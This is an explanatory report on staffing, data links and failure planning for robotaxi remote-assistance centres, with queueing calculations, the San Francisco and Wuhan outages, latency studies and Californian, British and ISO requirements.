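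Neither figure shows how long a car waits for an answer, which depends on how often cars request help, how long each answer takes and whether the requests come evenly or in clumps. A company with 43 cars per person could have idle staff, or cars stuck at junctions across town. McNamara's letter gives the two totals but lists operator-to-vehicle ratios among the information Waymo keeps confidential. Presumably the sensitive figures are those for particular cities and hours, which are the ones an assessor would need.

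### An ordinary hour

The California DMV requires the manufacturer to describe how it assigns requests to assistants and how it determines the number of assistants it needs at a given time, but it sets no ratio of assistants to vehicles. Call centres have used queueing theory for decades to work out how many agents they need, and the same method works here.

Take an invented operator with 1,000 driverless cars on the road for 20 hours a day. Each car sends one request an hour on average, an answer takes 30 seconds, and 12 assistants are on duty. An hour's requests amount to 30,000 seconds of work, and one person can do at most 3,600 seconds of work in an hour. The average number of busy assistants, called the load, is therefore:

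A = 1,000 × 30 / 3,600 = 8.3

Nine people could just do the work if the requests arrived at perfectly regular intervals. They don't. Sometimes fifteen cars ask within half a minute, and sometimes three do. The Erlang C formula, named after a Danish engineer who studied telephone exchanges, gives the chance that a new request finds everybody busy. For N people on duty:

P(wait) = W / (S + W)

S = 1 + A + A²/2! + … + A^(N−1)/(N−1)!

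W = (A^N / N!) × N / (N − A)

Each term of S is the relative weight of having a given number of people busy, from 0 to 11, which leaves at least one free. W is the combined weight of all situations in which all 12 are busy, with or without a queue. Here S is about 3,588 and W is about 766, so the chance of waiting is 766 / (3,588 + 766), or about 18%.

How long the wait lasts depends on the spare capacity, N − A. With an average answer of 30 seconds, the chance of waiting longer than t seconds is:

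P(wait longer than t) = P(wait) × e^(−(N − A) × t / 30)

For ten seconds this gives about 5%. Running the same sums for other numbers of staff shows how much the last few people matter:

| On duty | Requests that wait | Wait over 10 seconds | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 76% | 61% | 34 seconds |
| 10 | 49% | 28% | 9 seconds |
| 12 | 18% | 5% | 1.4 seconds |
| 14 | 5% | 0.8% | 0.3 seconds |

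The fleet sends 20,000 requests a day, so even a small percentage of delays affects many requests. With 12 people, about 1,000 requests a day wait longer than ten seconds and about 90 wait longer than half a minute. Whether these waits are acceptable depends on where the cars are standing.

Keeping 12 seats filled for 20 hours a day, seven days a week, takes 1,680 working hours a week. An agent on May Mobility's shift pattern works 6 hours 55 minutes of each shift after breaks, or about 35 hours in a five-shift week. The operator would need 49 such agents before allowing for holidays, sickness and training.

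A reviewer should check each of the formula's assumptions separately. One is that average demand is steady. If a wet Friday evening brings one and a half requests per car per hour, or if answers take 45 seconds, the load rises to 12.5. Twelve people then cannot keep up, and the queue grows until demand falls. Staffing to the daily average is therefore a mistake, and McNamara writes that Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to set its staffing levels.

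It also assumes that any assistant can take any request, which isn't true when assistants are certified by type of request. If the 12 assistants are split into two teams of six, each certified for half of the requests, the share of requests that wait rises from 18% to 33%, and the share that waits over ten seconds rises from 5% to 18%. Waiting increases even though the total work and staff are the same, because one team can be overloaded while people in the other sit idle. Training some staff for both kinds of work removes much of this increase.

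The formula assumes many short answer times and few very long ones, which is another reason to keep crashes out of the ordinary queue. It also assumes that every request stays in the queue until somebody answers it, but Waymo's ADS settles most of its questions before a person replies. For such a fleet the formula overstates the waiting, and the company should base its calculation on the requests that take up somebody's time.

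### When every car asks at once

All of these corrections still assume that the cars' requests are independent, meaning that one car's request doesn't make another's more likely. But a fog bank, a faulty map update or a power cut can cause hundreds of cars to send the same request at the same time.

Suppose every car in the invented fleet sends one request within the same five minutes. The total work is 30,000 seconds, as in an ordinary hour, but it arrives twelve times as fast. After five minutes, 12 people have answered 120 requests and 880 cars are waiting. The staff finish the last request 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes, after the surge began, and the last car to send a request waits about 37 minutes. To keep pace during the five minutes, the centre would need 30,000 / 300 = 100 people.

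Even this is optimistic, because a car that gets its answer at one dark junction may send another request at the next. Cars stopped in the road also block others, which then send requests too. Police start to call about the blocked streets, and the staff who answer them may be the same people who would otherwise be clearing the queue of requests.

No company is likely to keep 100 people at their desks for an event that happens once a year, and calling in staff from home takes longer than the surge lasts. Because staffing alone cannot meet this demand, the safety case also has to cover what the cars do while they wait: whether they can carry on without an answer, how they choose a place to stop if they can't, and how many may end up in the same street. The stopping place matters because a 37-minute wait that would be a nuisance in a parking bay is dangerous in front of a fire station.

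Grouping the questions would also help. If the 1,000 cars are waiting at 50 dark junctions, and one answer applies to every car at a junction, 12 people can answer all 50 questions in about two minutes. But each wrong answer then reaches 20 cars.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic signals along major roads in San Francisco. Waymo's cars already had a rule to treat dark signals as four-way stops, but a car might also ask for a "confirmation check" before crossing, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The requests came in a spike and a backlog built up. The company acknowledged that slow responses added to the congestion in some cases.

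The Assembly Committee on Transportation counts 1,593 stops of two minutes or more by Waymo cars. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the cars leave the streets. An earlier analysis by the Senate Committee on Transportation, *SB 1246* (2026), reports that over a thousand vehicles froze. The Assembly's figure is safer to use because it is a count of stops rather than vehicles, and one car may have stopped several times.

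The timing of the requests, or the time each one took on a jammed street, probably mattered more than the total number over the day. If all 7,000 crossings had prompted a request and each answer had taken 30 seconds, the work would have come to roughly 58 hours, or about 50 minutes for each of 70 people. The true number of requests may have been much lower, since Waymo describes them as occasional. However, the figure of 70 people dates from two months later, and those people serve other cities too.

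Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the mobile networks also failed in places. Some cars may therefore have had trouble reaching the centre, which more staff would not have fixed.

The jam then grew worse because robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) drew attention to pictures of this. Clearing such a jam means moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the centre handles each car's request separately. An assistant who takes the oldest request may help a car that other cars are still blocking. Somebody needs to see the whole street and have the power to change the order in which requests are handled.

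Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw no sign of a software failure in the cars, and called the event an "operational management failure". Three days later, Waymo nevertheless promised a software update across the fleet to handle power cuts better, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025). Both views are reasonable. Managers could have withdrawn the cars sooner, as Zoox says it would when its staff are too busy. But given the numbers, removing the check makes more sense than hiring people to carry it out. Since engineers presumably added the check for a reason, the company would first have to show that cars cross dark junctions safely without it.

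Responding better to power cuts does not show that a centre can handle other surges. Koopman also argued, in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), that regulators who have seen a blackout go wrong should demand proof that the company can handle an earthquake. An earthquake would combine failed traffic lights with damaged roads, failed networks and fire engines on the main streets. A company could rehearse for one by replaying the requests from 20 December in a simulated centre and taking one of its sites offline halfway through.

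### How many vehicles one person can watch

Researchers have run experiments to find how many vehicles one person can supervise. The Senate Committee on Transportation found results ranging from two to twelve, with no agreement on an ideal number. This range is not surprising, since the limit must depend on what the person has to do for each vehicle.

*Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, by Bogg and Birrell, had more influence in California than any other study. Participants supervised simulated automated vehicles, and the design separated watching from intervening and driving. According to the Assembly Committee on Transportation, participants' situational awareness and decisions were best with five vehicles, and the useful range was five to seven. They could cope with brief surges of up to nine before they began to miss cases that needed them. With only three vehicles, they micromanaged,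 mistook normal driving for a fault and took vehicles over unnecessarily.

The Assembly committee's summary describes nine as a peak that people can handle for a while, whereas the Senate committee's describes it as a standing load that may work in some conditions but puts performance at risk during a surge. A company planning its staffing should use the more cautious reading.

Waymo's assistants look at one car at a time, when that car requests help, whereas the study measured people who had to keep several in mind and notice trouble unprompted. The results therefore do not show that 43 vehicles per person is too many for Waymo. For a company that relies on its staff to notice hazards, 43 would be far outside the range that worked in the study. A fairer experiment on assistants would raise the number of requests per hour and record errors and answer times. It should also include a burst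 of requests after an hour without any, because a surge could follow a quiet period.

### The rise and fall of a legal ratio

In California, Senator Dave Cortese's bill SB 1246, sponsored by the service workers' union SEIU, originally required one remote assistant or driver for every three robotaxis at all times. Amendments in May 2026, after the hearing recorded in the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1246* (2026), changed the ratio to one to five. The summary in the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026) shows that the 15 June version no longer set a ratio.

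The industry's trade association had argued against putting any ratio into statute. The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), a submission from a free-market think tank, objected to "rigid, prescriptive rules" in place of performance-based standards. The invented fleet partly supports that objection. At one person to five cars, it would have 200 people on duty, twice as many as the five-minute surge requires. On an ordinary day each of them would work for about two and a half minutes an hour, and people so idle would be unlikely to stay alert. The ratio would also require the same 200 people for a fleet of equal size whose cars needed help ten times as often.

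The governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026, and its requirements take effect on 1 July 2028. The signed text replaces the old ratio with a duty on manufacturers to staff their centres so that remote assistants or drivers can "immediately respond" whenever someone or something requests support. Manufacturers must also secure enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous sessions identified in their own hazard analysis and planning. Some online summaries still describe the old ratio, including the one at the top of GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), although the signed text is on the same page. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) observes that the amendments seem to have met at least some of the industry's concerns.

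Taken literally, "immediately" is a stricter standard than either ratio. Even with 20 people on duty, about nine of the invented fleet's 20,000 daily requests would arrive while everybody was busy. During the surge, a staff of 12 would break the rule within seconds. The rule exempts only cars whose mobile connection is affected by a wider network failure outside the manufacturer's control. That might have excused some of the delays in San Francisco, but not a backlog of requests that had already reached the centre. Manufacturers will have to propose a workable meaning, such as a maximum wait for each type of request, and defend it.

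The law also requires manufacturers to send local incident technicians at once when a car blocks traffic or an emergency official asks for one. The DMV must consider simultaneous incidents when it sets guidelines for arrival times. City and county lawyers can seek penalties if no technician is sent. These penalties do not apply to slow answers from the remote centre, but the DMV cannot renew a permit or approve an expansion unless the manufacturer certifies that it complies.

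The quarterly records that manufacturers must supply also omit how long each car's request waits in the queue. Companies will need that figure anyway, because California's definition of a safety case already requires the description of remote operations to include response times. An average will not be enough, since a centre can answer within seconds almost all year and still leave hundreds of cars waiting on one Saturday in December.

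## The data link, the workstation and what happens when they fail

Even if an assistant is free the moment a car requests help, the assistant sees the street slightly late, and the answer takes time to travel back. This delay, called latency, is usually less than a second. That is tiny compared with the 37-minute queue in the invented fleet's surge, and nobody would notice it for most questions. In remote driving, though, latency largely determines how fast the car can safely go.

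### From the camera to the screen and back

Suppose a remote driver steers the taxi through the gap in the cones. The car's camera captures an image, which the onboard computer compresses because raw video would overwhelm a mobile connection. The network carries it to the centre, where a computer unpacks it and the monitor displays it at the next refresh. The driver has to notice what has changed and decide what to do. The command then travels back over the network, the car's computer converts it into instructions for the steering motor, and the wheels turn.

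Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, timed this loop, apart from the human part, on a research car in Luxembourg City. Sensors on the car's steering wheel and the remote one recorded when each began to move. An LED in front of the car's camera lit up as the car's wheel turned, and a light sensor on the remote monitor recorded when the flash appeared there. Over a commercial 5G network the loop took about half a second:

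| Stage | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Camera | about 120 ms |
| Preparing the video for sending | 39 ms |
| Mobile network, car to centre | 15 ms |
| Processing the video on arrival | 11 ms |
| Monitor | 8 ms |
| Reading the remote steering wheel | 5 ms |
| Processing the command, at both ends | 20 ms |
| Mobile network, centre to car | 10 ms |
| Turning the car's steering | about 270 ms |

The team estimated the camera and steering figures by subtracting the other stages from the totals. Even so, the mobile network accounts for only about 25 of the 499 milliseconds, or 5%, and the older 4G network was barely slower. A better mobile contract would therefore do little to reduce latency.

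However, the car stood in a car park throughout, whereas a moving car switches between masts and passes through patches of poor coverage. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier experiment in the same city, in which the camera-to-screen delay averaged 202 milliseconds but ranged from 150 to more than 300. During about four minutes of remote driving, the steering lagged behind the command by up to 750 milliseconds. This variation is a problem in itself. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (Cauchi, Solida and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people coped better with a small, steady delay than with a changing one. A driver can learn to steer a little early if the lag is constant.

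American companies report one-way delays of a similar size. Waymo gives a median of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. May Mobility reported an average of 100 to 140 milliseconds to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, with a worst case of 500. Nuro reported 200, and Zoox a worst case of 333. Motional's delay is 300 milliseconds from car to agent and 80 from agent to car. Aurora and Tesla supplied neither an average nor a worst case. The omission matters more for Tesla because its staff can drive the cars.

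These numbers are hard to compare without knowing what each company measured. A "one-way" delay could run from the camera lens to the screen or only from one end of the network to the other. In Luxembourg, it would be 193 milliseconds by the first definition and 15 by the second. An assessor should ask which events mark the start and end of each measurement.

### How far the car travels in the meantime

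This calculation assumes a total link delay of 0.3 seconds for picture and command, which is more generous than the Luxembourg result, and a human reaction time of one second. The car therefore travels for 1.3 seconds before the brakes start to work, covering about 5.8 metres at 10 mph and 17 metres at 30 mph. The table adds the braking distance for a hard stop on a dry road, at 7 metres per second squared.

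| Speed | Link delay | Reaction | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 km/h (under 4 mph) | 0.5 m | 1.7 m | 0.2 m | 2.4 m |
| 10 mph | 1.3 m | 4.5 m | 1.4 m | 7.2 m |
| 30 mph | 4.0 m | 13.4 m | 12.8 m | 30 m |

At 30 mph, the link adds only 4 metres to the roughly 26 that a driver in the seat needs to react and brake, but that could still be the difference between stopping short of a pedestrian and hitting them. Latency probably causes more trouble in ordinary steering. A driver repeatedly turns the wheel, looks at the result and corrects it. If the result appears half a second late, the driver may correct an error that has already gone, and the car begins to weave.

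Published limits on latency seem to contradict each other. Markey's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Provost and colleagues cite a recommended maximum of 170 milliseconds, from a 2007 paper on remotely controlled robots, and a finding that performance was unacceptable beyond 500 milliseconds, from a 2002 paper on multiplayer computer games. Neither paper is strong evidence about cars. SAAM's *Minimum requirements for the remote supervision of automated vehicles in Switzerland*, a summary from the Swiss association for automated mobility, reports that delays of up to 850 milliseconds did not impair manoeuvring at speeds of up to 6 km/h.

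Differences in vehicle speed explain much of the disagreement about latency limits. At 6 km/h a vehicle covers 1.4 metres in 850 milliseconds, while at 30 mph it covers 4 metres in 300 milliseconds. A latency limit is therefore of little use in a safety case without a speed limit.

This also explains why remote driving tends to be slow. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2025), the international standard usually known as ISO 7856, covers remote support for slow driverless vehicles on fixed routes. It limits remote driving to 6 km/h and 60 seconds, which allows at most 100 metres, and the vehicle must be stationary at the start and the end. Testouri and colleagues considered their car safe to drive remotely below 20 km/h, based on the measured delays rather than trials with obstacles. Tesla's limit of 10 mph (about 16 km/h) may be justified, but Tesla would need to show its worst delay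 as well as its top speed.

### When advice goes out of date

Latency hardly matters when a stopped taxi needs help with traffic cones, because the cones will be in the same place half a second later. Markey's office acknowledges that neither research nor federal standards have identified a delay at which remote assistance becomes dangerous. There may be no single threshold, since the danger depends on what else is moving while the remote assistant decides what to do.

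ISO 7856 gives the example of a shuttle that has stopped in a bus bay and whose sensors do not reach far enough behind it to determine whether it may pull out. The shuttle sends a request to an assistant, who looks through additional cameras and tells it when the road is clear. Suppose that the link has Motional's delays and the assistant takes two seconds to look and press a button. When the answer arrives, the picture it is based on is 2.4 seconds old, and a car approaching at 30 mph has come 32 metres closer.

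Most of that delay comes from the assistant, so a faster link would help only a little. The shuttle cannot check the answer, because it asked about something it could not see. One remedy is for the shuttle to attach the time of the picture to its question and reject any answer based on a picture more than, say, three seconds old. This requires the vehicle's and the centre's clocks to agree, and ISO 7856 already requires them to match to within 0.05 seconds. Partly because of the assistant's workload, the standard's scenarios leave out left turns, which cross the oncoming lane in right-hand traffic.

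A frozen picture is harder to spot than a late one, because video that has stopped on an empty street looks just like live video of an empty street. The workstation should display the age of the picture and cover the picture with a warning once it is too old. ISO 7856 requires the system to inform remote staff of the state of the connection.

### Joining a scene halfway through

A remote assistant joins partway through events, without having watched the road for the past minute as a driver in the seat would have. An assistant who connects just after a police officer has waved the car on sees only an officer standing in the road. According to Future Transport News, Khastgir and Kim described situational awareness in their 2025 talk as the ability to perceive, understand and predict events, and warned that showing data on a screen does not mean the operator understands it.

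A remote assistant needs to see what has just happened, so Waymo lets staff rewind the video. The assistant also needs views to the sides and rear, because the reason for a stop is often outside the forward camera's frame. The screen should show which objects the ADS has detected and its next planned action. Otherwise, an assistant who can see a cyclist may assume that the ADS has detected the cyclist too. Microphones outside the car can pick up sirens, shouted instructions and level-crossing bells, and one inside can reveal that a passenger is frightened or has opened a door. ISO 7856 lists audio and video from outside and inside the vehicle among the data that the link may have to carry.

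The equipment depends on the task. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, a paper on where remote operation should be allowed, observes that assistants can usually work with a mouse and keyboard. Testouri and colleagues' remote driver had a 49-inch curved monitor, pedals, a steering wheel with force feedback and a seat that moved with the car. But the video came from a single lens with a 170-degree view, so the driver could not see all the way round. An elaborate workstation is therefore not good evidence that the driver is aware of the car's surroundings. *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) argues that the workstation does not determine whether someone is assisting or driving, and that the task comes first and the workstation should be designed around it.

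Disconnecting from a vehicle needs as much care as connecting to it. For *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), experts described remote operation step by step, from the first notification until the operator disconnects. They said operators keep watching after giving an instruction to see how the vehicle carries it out. One expert stressed that the vehicle must signal to a remote driver when self-driving is available again. If the driver wrongly thinks the ADS has taken over and lets go of the controls, neither is controlling the vehicle.

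Khastgir and Kim say research on remote operators' awareness, workload and vigilance is still limited. Bogg and Birrell's results on watching several vehicles at once do not show how long an assistant needs to understand one unfamiliar junction.

Companies could adapt the study in *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) to find out how long staff need to understand a scene. Its 23 participants each tried three ways of guiding vehicles past roadworks: planning a path, guiding the trajectory and setting waypoints. Up to four vehicles requested help at the same time. Because everybody used all three methods, differences between people did not distort the comparison. A company could start each scene just after something important had happened, blank the screen after five, ten or twenty seconds, and ask, for example, where a cyclist was and what a van was about to do. If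 most staff need ten seconds to answer correctly, the centre should not reward them for responding to vehicles within five.

### When the link, the server or the site fails

The safety case has to cover both ends of each failure, since a sensible response in the centre is no help to a car that cannot receive it. A reasonable set of responses might look like this:

| Failure | What the vehicle does | What the centre does | Evidence that both work |
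|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded link: the picture is late or jerky | Keeps driving itself; refuses remote driving and outdated advice | Warns staff that the picture is old; stops giving time-critical advice | Tests with added delay and lost data, and drives through the worst coverage on the routes |
| Lost link | Continues to a safe stopping place if it needs help; stops if someone was driving it remotely | Records the last position, tries another channel and sends a crew after a set time | Deliberate disconnections on every type of road and during every remote function |
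| Failed server: the network works but requests go nowhere | Detects the missing replies and treats the link as lost | Switches to a standby server, then reconnects cars in groups | Unannounced switch-overs under a full load of requests |
| Failed site | Behaves as usual, but may wait longer | Sends requests to other sites; withdraws cars if too few staff remain | Drills at the busiest hour, with waiting times recorded |
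| Total outage | Finds a safe stopping place without help, away from other stopped cars if possible | Reaches police and passengers by separate means; sends crews | Fleet-wide simulation, road tests and a rehearsal with the emergency services |

The time a car is allowed to drive without a connection should depend on the road ahead. A car that stops as soon as the signal drops will stop in every tunnel where that happens. If it drives on indefinitely, it may reach a junction where it needs advice that nobody can give. Markey's office reports that companies often design their cars to reach a minimal risk condition if they cannot communicate with staff in time, and objects that this assumes a car can get off the road without guidance. The objection is fair, and testing can show whether a car is able to do so.

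If the link fails during remote driving, the vehicle has no driver. Under ISO 7856 the ADS is on standby while a person drives, so the equipment on board has to check the connection continuously and bring the vehicle to a standstill or minimal risk condition if the connection is inadequate. A vehicle braking hard from 6 km/h stops in about 20 centimetres, but at 30 mph a sudden stop in a traffic lane could cause a collision from behind. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) proposes deciding where to allow remote operation based on the vehicle's ability to reach a safe stop, which seems a better test than signal strength alone.

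A second connection makes a complete loss less likely. In Modena, Italy, Cauchi and colleagues sent the same video over 5G and short-range radio to roadside units while the car averaged 30 km/h. The radio was faster in 96.7% of the comparisons but worked only near the roadside units, and 5G filled the gaps. However, two connections do not help much if both depend on the same electricity supply. San Francisco's power cut took down parts of the mobile network as well as the traffic lights.

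The server that assigns a car's requests can fail while the car still has an excellent signal. A working phone connection therefore does not prove that anybody will receive the requests, so the car also needs a regular message from the assignment software. When the server comes back, the waiting requests may all arrive at once.

A site failure is partly a staffing problem. Suppose the invented fleet's 12 assistants are split evenly between two sites. If one site loses power, the six people at the other have enough work for 8.3, and the queue grows until the failed site recovers or cars leave the road. The operator could keep 12 people at each site, which is expensive, or withdraw half of the 1,000 cars, which cuts the work to enough for 4.2 people. The two sites also need separate login systems, servers and network connections, because otherwise one fault could disable both.

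### The Wuhan outage

On the evening of 31 March 2026, cars from Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, stopped all over Wuhan. Police began to receive calls at about 8:57 pm (Zhang, 2026, *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption*). Videos showed cars standing on main roads and elevated highways with their hazard lights flashing while other drivers steered around them. Police and transport officials went out to help the company's staff.

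A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police. Local media said some had been inside for nearly two hours. Police reported no injuries, but *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions online videos of other vehicles hitting stopped robotaxis from behind.

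The cause is less certain. Police cited a "system failure", based on a preliminary investigation. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on the Chinese news site Phoenix 100 days after the outage, says the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a "minimal risk strategy" that made them stop where they were. It adds that passengers could not get effective help through the SOS buttons or the telephones on the rear screens. Without an official finding, this remains one columnist's account.

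If the account is right, the cars behaved as designed. Stopping in place might be tolerable for one car on a quiet street, but it is a poor response for 100 cars on ring roads. A test of one disconnected car would not have revealed the difference. The safety case needs to cover where all the cars would be if they lost their links at 9 pm, and how many would have somewhere safe to stop.

The failed help buttons suggest also testing whether passengers' calls pass through the same platform as the cars' requests. If they do, one fault can leave the passengers without help just as all the cars stop. A cheap safeguard would be a telephone number that passengers can call from their own phones, with staff who can answer it when the platform is down.

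China then suspended new licences for highly automated vehicles and told local governments to strengthen their safety reviews, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The authorisations were available again by 23 July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). 凤凰网 reports that a draft national standard completed in June would require the ADS to handle an unstable connection or failed remote assistance by itself. That rule would address the behaviour the column describes, although an operator would still have to show where its cars end up.

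### What the British and ISO documents ask for

BSI's *System aspects for remote operation of vehicles* (BSI Flex 1886, 2024) is the technical part of the two-part British guidance. It relates the class of remote operation to the vehicle's speed and operational design domain, and covers connectivity, security, software updates and the information that staff receive. An annex gives a non-exhaustive list of items to include in a safety case. The document applies to both trials and commercial deployment.

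Flex 1886 and BSI Flex 1887 are both guides. Flex 1886 leaves out training, competence and workstations, which Flex 1887 covers. The second version of Flex 1887, BSI's *Human factors for remote operations of vehicles* (2025), gives guidance on selecting, training and assessing staff, designing the workplace and workstation, and how people interact with the system. Its present scope stops at trials in preparation for early deployment, so a company running a commercial service cannot simply cite it as covering the whole operation.

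ISO 7856 is more demanding, with performance requirements and test procedures. It covers latency, how often information must refresh, and the "distance error due to latency", which is how much the remote picture can misstate the distance to the fastest-moving other road user. The last measure is useful because it combines delay with speed. The standard applies only to vehicles that travel at up to 32 km/h on predefined routes, so it suits a shuttle on a business park much better than a robotaxi on a dual carriageway.

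Two further ISO projects concern remote support more generally. According to *Intelligent transport systems*, an entry from the German standards body DIN, the classification work that Khastgir announced is ISO/AWI PAS 26361 and started on 20 January 2026. It is meant to cover performance requirements as well as categories. The other project, described in ISO's *Road Vehicles*, has reached the committee draft stage and sets out principles based on what people can and cannot do well from a distance, including handovers and dealing with passengers. It covers remote monitors and assistants but not remote drivers. An operator of faster robotaxis therefore cannot take its latency limits from ISO 7856 and has to derive them from its own speeds, roads and types of request.

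## Writing the system description of the centre

Once a company knows what its remote staff may do, how many it needs and how long the vehicles' video takes to reach them, it has to explain this to an assessor who may never have visited the centre. California and Britain both published lists of required contents in the spring of 2026, but neither arranged them as a single document. A Californian applicant describes the centre in the safety case, its staffing documents, a certificate about the communication link and a public plan for the emergency services. If a different team writes each of these, the documents will probably contradict one another. It is safer to write one master description and draw each document from it.

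### What California requires

California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* divides the description of a safety case into 14 elements. For several of them, such as cybersecurity, the regulations only suggest what a company "may include". For remote operations, the ninth element, section 227.02(xx)(9) makes these contents compulsory:

- what triggers a request for assistance, the criteria for starting a session, and response times
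- the data that the assistant receives, such as camera feeds and vehicle speed, and how these help the assistant to understand the scene
- the communication infrastructure, the average and maximum latency between vehicle and assistant, and the tests showing that operations can cope with it
- the training process for remote assistants or remote drivers

A company need only give a "broad summary" of the triggers, which unfortunately allows a vague one. However, the element on remote operations is not limited to "non-proprietary aspects", as the element on system design is. A company cannot leave out its entry on grounds of commercial secrecy, though it can ask the department to keep the entry confidential.

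Section 227.40(a)(1) adds two staffing items: how requests reach particular assistants, and how the company determines how many assistants must be available at a given time. A company that drives vehicles remotely must also list the driving tasks, the circumstances in which they may occur and its system for assigning people to those tasks.

Under section 227.42(f)(1), the manufacturer must certify that each vehicle has a link through which it can seek and receive support. The certificate must cover how the company continuously monitors the vehicle and the link over a redundant network, what protects the vehicle if the link fails or gets worse, and who does what once a vehicle has reached a minimal risk condition. It must also include descriptions and photographs of the workstation's screens, speakers, keyboards, joysticks or steering wheels. If the company says it only gives advice but a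 photograph shows a steering wheel, the assessor should ask what the wheel is for, although its presence does not prove that anybody drives remotely.

The description should state whether software or a person continuously monitors the vehicles. Otherwise, an assessor may assume that a person is watching when nobody is. Waymo says its assistants do not continuously monitor its cars, but this need not break the rule, which requires "a system and process" and could be met by software that raises an alarm.

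### Which items also apply to commercial service

California distinguishes testing from deployment, which includes carrying passengers or goods for a fee. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* carries over all of these items, partly by reference and partly by repeating the text:

| Disclosure | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Remote operations element of the safety case | 227.02(xx)(9) | Same element, through 228.08(a)(1)(C) |
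| Assignment of requests; number of assistants | 227.40(a)(1) | Same rule, through 228.06 |
| Remote driving tasks; fatigue | 227.38(b) | Same rule, through 228.06 |
| Link, redundancy, fallback, workstation | 227.42(f)(1)(A)–(E) | Same text, in 228.08(b)(1)(A)–(E) |
| When the company must submit a new safety case description | At renewal, and with certain changes | With certain changes; the permit has no end date |

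None of the disclosures therefore applies only to driverless testing. The remote operations element does not apply to tests with a driver in the seat. For deployment, each plan or report must also include a summary of at least two pages and a signed certification, under penalty of perjury, that its contents are correct.

The last row of the table matters most. A testing permit lasts two years, and the manufacturer has to submit a new description to renew it. A deployment permit remains valid until the department suspends or revokes it or the manufacturer gives it up. Until then, a new description is due only with an amended application. The seven changes that require an amended application concern the vehicle and where and when it drives, such as a new area or a top speed more than 15 mph higher. None of them concerns the centre, so a company could triple its fleet on the same streets, or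 move its assistants to another country, without having to submit a new description.

The deployment rules might close part of this gap by requiring written notice, within ten business days, of "any changes to remote assistants or remote drivers". Read literally, this would require notice of every resignation. That seems unlikely to be intended, because California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules calls individual permits for assistants an unnecessary burden, given the high turnover of such staff. The requirement also does not clearly cover a cut in the number of people on duty.

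### What Britain requires

The Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) is guidance for companies that want to run vehicles in Great Britain without a safety driver. An application must describe the "supporting operations", including any remote operations, where staff carry them out, and the plans for responding to incidents. It must also address staff safety, the physical security of the centre and insider risk, the danger that somebody with legitimate access misuses it.

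The operator then has to show that it has tested response plans and fallback procedures and that remote assistance is "limited to advice only". Evidence on the link covers bandwidth and coverage as well as latency. These requirements also apply to any contractor that does part of the operator's work.

Every role in the centre needs its own risk assessment. The Department for Transport suggests considering whether the person in that role can influence a vehicle's path, set goals for several vehicles at once, override a safety system, see sensitive data or speak to passengers. It expects more detail from a company with many vehicles or a high degree of control over them. A company that cannot provide the suggested evidence may propose an alternative if it explains why it is equivalent.

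Each list covers something the other omits. California's list omits the assistants' location, although two of Waymo's four sites are in the Philippines. The British guidance has no direct equivalent of California's staffing item; the closest phrase is "levels of support required".

The Californian and British requirements may also conflict. In California, a remote assistant must be able to bring a vehicle to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there, with the ADS doing nothing. An order to stop is not obviously "advice only". A company applying in both places could explain that the person gives the order and the ADS carries it out, but it would be wise to settle this with the British authorities in the discussions they expect before an application.

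### One template from both lists

The combined requirements fit under ten headings. The order of the headings matters because an assessor must know what staff may do when a vehicle requests help before judging the triggers for those requests, and must know the triggers before judging the number of staff.

| Item | What to state | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and limits | Service, area, hours and largest fleet; what the centre does not do | Both, mostly elsewhere in the application |
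| 2. Functions | Each job the staff do, and who or what performs the dynamic driving task meanwhile | Both |
| 3. Authority | What each role may order, and what the ADS may refuse | Both |
| 4. Triggers | What makes a vehicle request help; response times | California |
| 5. Staffing rule | How requests reach people, how many must be on duty, and their training | California; Britain adds health and working hours |
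| 6. Data and link | What staff see and why it is enough; latency and tests; monitoring; workstation | Both, with more detail in California |
| 7. Fallback | What happens after a lost link, an unanswered request or a stop | Both, except for the unanswered request |
| 8. Sites | Locations, access, insider risk, and protection against power cuts, fire and weather | Britain |
| 9. Interfaces | What passes between the centre and contractors, crews, police and others, and who is responsible | Both, in scattered places |
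| 10. Change history | What changed, when, who approved it and whom the company told | Mostly good practice |

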